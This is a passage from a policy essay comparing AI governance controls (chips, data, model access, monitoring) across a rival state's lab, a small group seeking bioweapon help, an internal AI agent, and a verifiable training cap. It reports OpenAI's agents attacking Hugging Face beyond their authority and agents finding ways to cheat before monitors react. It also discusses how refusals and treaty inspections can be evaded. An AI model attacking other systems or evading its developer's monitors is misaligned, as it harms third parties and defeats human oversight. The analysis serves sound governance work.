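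| Training cap: data | Little use | Neither | No | Yes | Developers |
| Training cap: model access | Little use | Can test models after training | No | Yes | Developers |
| Training cap: monitoring | Needed | With consent, or by spying | Not yet, for fast runs | Yes | Both states |

### A rival state's laboratory

Chips are the only item in the table that a government can keep from a foreign laboratory before it starts training. A laboratory in Beijing can collect web pages as easily as one in California, and American inspectors can't enter it. Restricting access to American models may make distillation harder, but a laboratory with enough chips can train a model without it.

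Whether withholding chips is enough depends on how many get through. On top of the third of China's advanced compute that the Institute for Progress forecast would be rented abroad by the end of 2027, it expected another 7 per cent to come from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States stopped both completely, China would have about 60 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. If its compute doubles every year, the time needed to make up the loss is:

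log2(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.74 years, or about nine months

No government will stop both completely, and those that try must find out who is renting and where the chips have gone, so compute control needs monitoring here. In December members of Congress were planning to add chip tracking and limits on cloud access to the annual defence bill, according to UA.News' *《南华早报》：中国将与美国国会两党接触*, which relays the South China Morning Post.

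Some new evidence also bears on whether the United States can reverse its decision. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The low orders fit the warning that buyers who have been cut off don't come back, but they aren't conclusive, because the licences carry strict conditions and Chinese firms may be waiting for newer chips.

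China has leverage too. On 24 November it extended a pause in its restrictions on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in chips and military equipment. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry told reporters that the country still had "many options" for responding to the latest chip rules. So the United States can withhold chips only as far as it is willing to risk losing these minerals.

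### A small group and a biological weapon

A small group doesn't need to train a frontier model. Suppose it downloads one with 400 billion parameters and asks for 1,000 long answers. At 8 × 10^14 operations each, on chips running at 10 per cent of 10^15 operations a second:

1,000 × (8 × 10^14) ÷ 10^14 = 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours of one chip's time

The weights don't fit on one chip, so the group would need about ten, but it could rent them for an afternoon. No compute threshold or export rule would flag such a small job.

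If the group uses a hosted model instead, refusals and monitoring depend on each other, because a group that can keep opening accounts will eventually get past most refusals.

But the group can choose its model. Suppose five models are capable enough to help, four of them refuse 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and the fifth can be downloaded with no safeguards. The group will use the fifth, so the safeguards on the other four won't protect anyone from it. Once people can download a model, the main safeguard left is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge. Filtering the training data can keep out rare knowledge, at least in small models, as long as the group can't get the missing data and train the model on it. If the data is already public, none of the four controls can reliably deny this group help.

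Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish between weakening offence and strengthening defence, and the gaps in all four controls are a good reason to spend more on defence. A group that gets instructions from a model still has to make the pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer, which works equally well against someone who learned the method from a library. These checks may therefore be the most useful control for this problem, although they are not a control over AI.

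### An internal model outside its authority

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI already had the chips, the data and the weights, so outsiders could not have stopped the attack by withholding them. OpenAI could have stopped the agents by cutting their network connection, revoking their permissions or shutting down the machines. Any of these would have worked, so no single one was necessary. But OpenAI had to know about the attack to use any of them, and it found out only after the attack had ended.

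New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident may help investigators, but an agent that can find a way to cheat within four hours will have acted long before a report is due. Only the developer's automatic monitors, and staff with authority to respond to their alerts, can act in time. Outside evaluators can help by finding gaps in those monitors before an agent does.

Controls on data give governments little leverage over hacking. A developer could try to train a model that knows nothing about hacking, but customers pay for models that can find security flaws. Filtering training data has also worked less well for changing how models behave than for limiting what they know.

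A mistaken pause costs money, as OpenAI complained after the attack, but the developer can restart the run. Since it can't undo a break-in at another company, there is reason to stop early, even on weak evidence. However, a developer that pauses on every false alarm will soon be tempted to ignore alarms.

### Verifying a cap on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, one chip gets through about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. The number of chips needed to break the cap within a year is therefore:

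10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 8,000

To verify the cap by counting chips, inspectors would have to find all but a few thousand of them. The lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 10,000, which would be enough to break the cap in under ten months. The central estimate is 140,000, and that many chips could break it in about three weeks if someone assembled them in one place. Counting chips as they leave the factory would be more reliable, because there are few factories to watch. But China would have to let inspectors into its chip plants, and the count would miss chips already sold.

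A higher cap is much easier to check. Eight thousand chips draw about 10 megawatts before cooling, which is ordinary for an industrial site. Breaking a cap of 10^28 in a year would take 800,000 chips and about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and would be very hard to hide from satellites. However, a cap of 10^28 would allow training runs a hundred times larger than the threshold in American state laws. Governments that wanted to hold AI ability steady would also have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improved, which would make cheating easier to hide.

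Inspectors could also visit data centres. Suppose a country declares 200 large sites, and inspectors visit 20 at random each month and always recognise a forbidden run. If the run lasts a year, their chance of catching it is:

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

The country might instead switch 100,000 chips from answering users' questions, which is lawful, to training. The chips would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days, and inspectors would have about a one-in-ten chance of visiting the right site in that time. Inspectors who visit occasionally can therefore catch slow cheating, but they would need to watch sites almost continuously to catch fast cheating.

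Checks on workloads might provide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness. Cloud companies' billing records are ready now, but they cover only each company's own customers and leave out firms that own their data centres. Software has also told AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the training. Even without disguise, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about 100 mistakes in 2,000 workloads, and each false alarm between rival states could cause a diplomatic row.

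Electricity meters have a similar weakness because they can reveal a large computing site but can't show whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari knows of no published figures on how often they would raise false alarms.

A meter inside each chip that counted its operations would deal with fast cheating better than any visit. One proposed design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion, they would take up at most:

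(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.005, or half of 1 per cent

A second design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the chip. This is easier to protect, but the whole design depends on one component. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia made them for debugging, and the chip's own software can access them. A state that wanted to cheat could probably tamper with them.

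Nobody has built a working prototype of a chip meter secure enough for a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the meters. If work started in December 2026, a treaty could rely on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated, and China could be making most of its own chips without meters. Ansari suggests lowering the technical standard from tamper-proof hardware to hardware that shows when somebody has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. Inspectors could use a broken seal to decide where to look next, though it wouldn't prove that a state had cheated.

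Cheating also requires people. Suppose 50 engineers know about a forbidden run, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of telling the other side within a year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If harsh punishment cuts each engineer's chance of speaking out to 0.2 per cent, the chance that at least one does falls to about 10 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be a better check on the United States than on China, so Beijing would have more reason than Washington to accept an agreement that relied on them. Still, secrets do come out of closed countries. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz, which Iran hadn't declared to inspectors.

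Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres without permission from the country they are watching. Infrared images can reveal a data centre's heat, and agencies can compare them with purchase records and intercepted messages. But a government might withhold its evidence to protect its sources, and agencies can be badly wrong, as US agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Inspectors can check an agency's suspicions on the ground, provided the agreement lets them visit undeclared sites.

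According to Ansari, neither the European Union nor the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. Governments could start by learning to check their own developers' reports, since they are unlikely to manage checks on a rival's developers before they can do that.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments' published statements are about talks and warnings, and none mentions a cap on training. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

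During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI.

On 10 November Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

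The channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered it. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and in July OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents. The channel also doesn't help catch cheats, because they have no reason to call.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, President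 Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Compliance would be even harder to verify than with a cap on training. A training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, but an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it without reading it.

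The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks closer to rules. But Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

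A modest first agreement doesn't rule out a stricter one later. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. By then each side had satellites that could count the other's missile silos. Satellites couldn't verify a limit on computing in the same way, because they can find a data centre but can't count the operations inside.

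### Removing one control at a time

Losing one of the four controls does not make the other three useless in any of the four problems. If it did, and each control independently worked 80 per cent of the time, all four would work together in only 41 per cent of cases (0.8^4).

Consider the internal model. Someone has to notice what it is doing and then stop it, either by revoking its permissions or by shutting down its chips. If each of these three steps works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of success is:

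0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77

This falls to 0.64 without the power to shut down the chips. It falls to zero without monitoring, because nobody knows there is anything to stop. Removing data control has almost no effect.

Without compute controls, nothing could stop the rival laboratory from training. Without monitoring, the law against selling chips would still raise costs, but more chips would get through because there would be no way to find those sold illegally. If American developers stopped limiting access to their models, the laboratory could copy more of their work, though this would matter less the better its own researchers are.

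The biological case depends on which models the group can get. As long as every capable model is hosted, removing either refusals or monitoring does serious damage. Monitoring without refusals at best helps the police afterwards. Once the group can download an equally capable model with no filtering, removing both controls from the hosted models would not help it further. Refusals would still be worth having, because a careless or impulsive person might ask a familiar chatbot but never set up a downloaded model.

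The training cap needs both control over compute, which gives the states a quantity to limit, and monitoring, which gives each state a reason to believe the other. These two controls also matter most in the case of the rival laboratory, but there one government can restrict chip sales on its own, while a cap requires each state to let the other see its data centres.

The case for combining controls is sound, but it doesn't support adopting all four everywhere. Each extra control also creates burdens, particularly early in the supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein list the bluntness of upstream interventions as a design factor. Using compute controls to prevent biological misuse would be an extreme example, because they would burden every laboratory that uses chips while barely inconveniencing the group.

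### Regulating the firm as a whole

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than particular models. A law might identify these companies by their spending on AI research and development. A supervisor could then examine everything that affects safety, including security, internal use of models, and how managers respond to warnings.

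Supervising the whole firm suits the internal model better than any rule about a single input or product. The Hugging Face attack came from a combination of faults that measuring any single model's training compute would not have revealed, and a supervisor of the whole firm wouldn't have to predict which part would fail.

A spending threshold also avoids some problems with compute thresholds. A company can't escape by training a smaller model and spending more compute on each answer, because the law counts both as spending. But followers can still escape. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls fourfold a year, an ability that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost this much in two years:

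$1 billion ÷ 4^2 = $62.5 million

A law that covers only companies spending at least $1 billion a year would miss a small firm that later develops the same ability. This is acceptable if the aim is to catch new dangers when they first appear, since that usually happens at the companies that spend the most. It is a serious gap if the danger remains after everyone knows about it, as with biological weapons.

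Regulating the firm does even less about people and states outside the government's reach. An American supervisor can tell OpenAI not to publish a model, but it can't stop a small group from using one that a Chinese company has already published. It has no authority over a rival state's laboratory either. If two states agreed to cap training, each would have to supervise its own firms, but neither could rely on the other's supervision if the other government had itself ordered a firm to break the cap.

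Regulating the whole firm doesn't replace monitoring either. A supervisor still has to see what the company is doing, and the company knows more about its own systems. American bank supervisors had staff inside the largest banks before the financial crisis of 2008 and didn't prevent it. Regulating the firm makes it easier to ask about everything, but six evaluators required to examine a whole company would have even less time for each part than six who examine one training run.

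The supervisor also needs a penalty that it will actually use. Closing a frontier developer would be so costly that a government might never do it, especially if its own agencies depended on the company. Suppose that a one-month closure would cost the company $1 billion but the supervisor has only a 1 per cent chance of ordering one, while it has a 60 per cent chance of imposing a $50 million fine. The expected penalties are:

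0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

0.6 × $50 million = $30 million

The smaller penalty deters more because the company believes a supervisor would impose it. The supervisor could go further by ordering the company to suspend one model or training run, which stops the dangerous activity directly and does less damage than closing the firm.
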